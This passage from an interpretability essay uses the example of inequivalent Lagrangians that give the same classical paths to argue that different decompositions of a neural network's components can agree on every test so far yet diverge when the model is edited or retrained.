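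The same set of paths can also follow from several inequivalent Lagrangians, and *Not so Classical Mechanics* reports that some systems have infinitely many. A particle with no forces on it moves at constant velocity according to both $L = \tfrac12\dot q^2$ and $L = e^{\dot q}$. The momentum is $\dot q$ in the first case and $e^{\dot q}$ in the second, and both stay constant. No observation of the particle's path could favour either Lagrangian. The paper adds that different Hamiltonians can lead to different quantum theories, so descriptions that agree in classical physics may disagree in quantum physics. Two decompositions that agree on every test so far could likewise disagree when someone edits the model or trains it further.

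Rotated coordinates for the residual stream are like the versions of mechanics for the spring, since each description can be derived from the other. Many decompositions can't be converted this way. In the earlier example of two heads that shared two jobs, the totals by job can't be calculated from the totals by head. The two divisions are still compatible, because both summarize the same four numbers.
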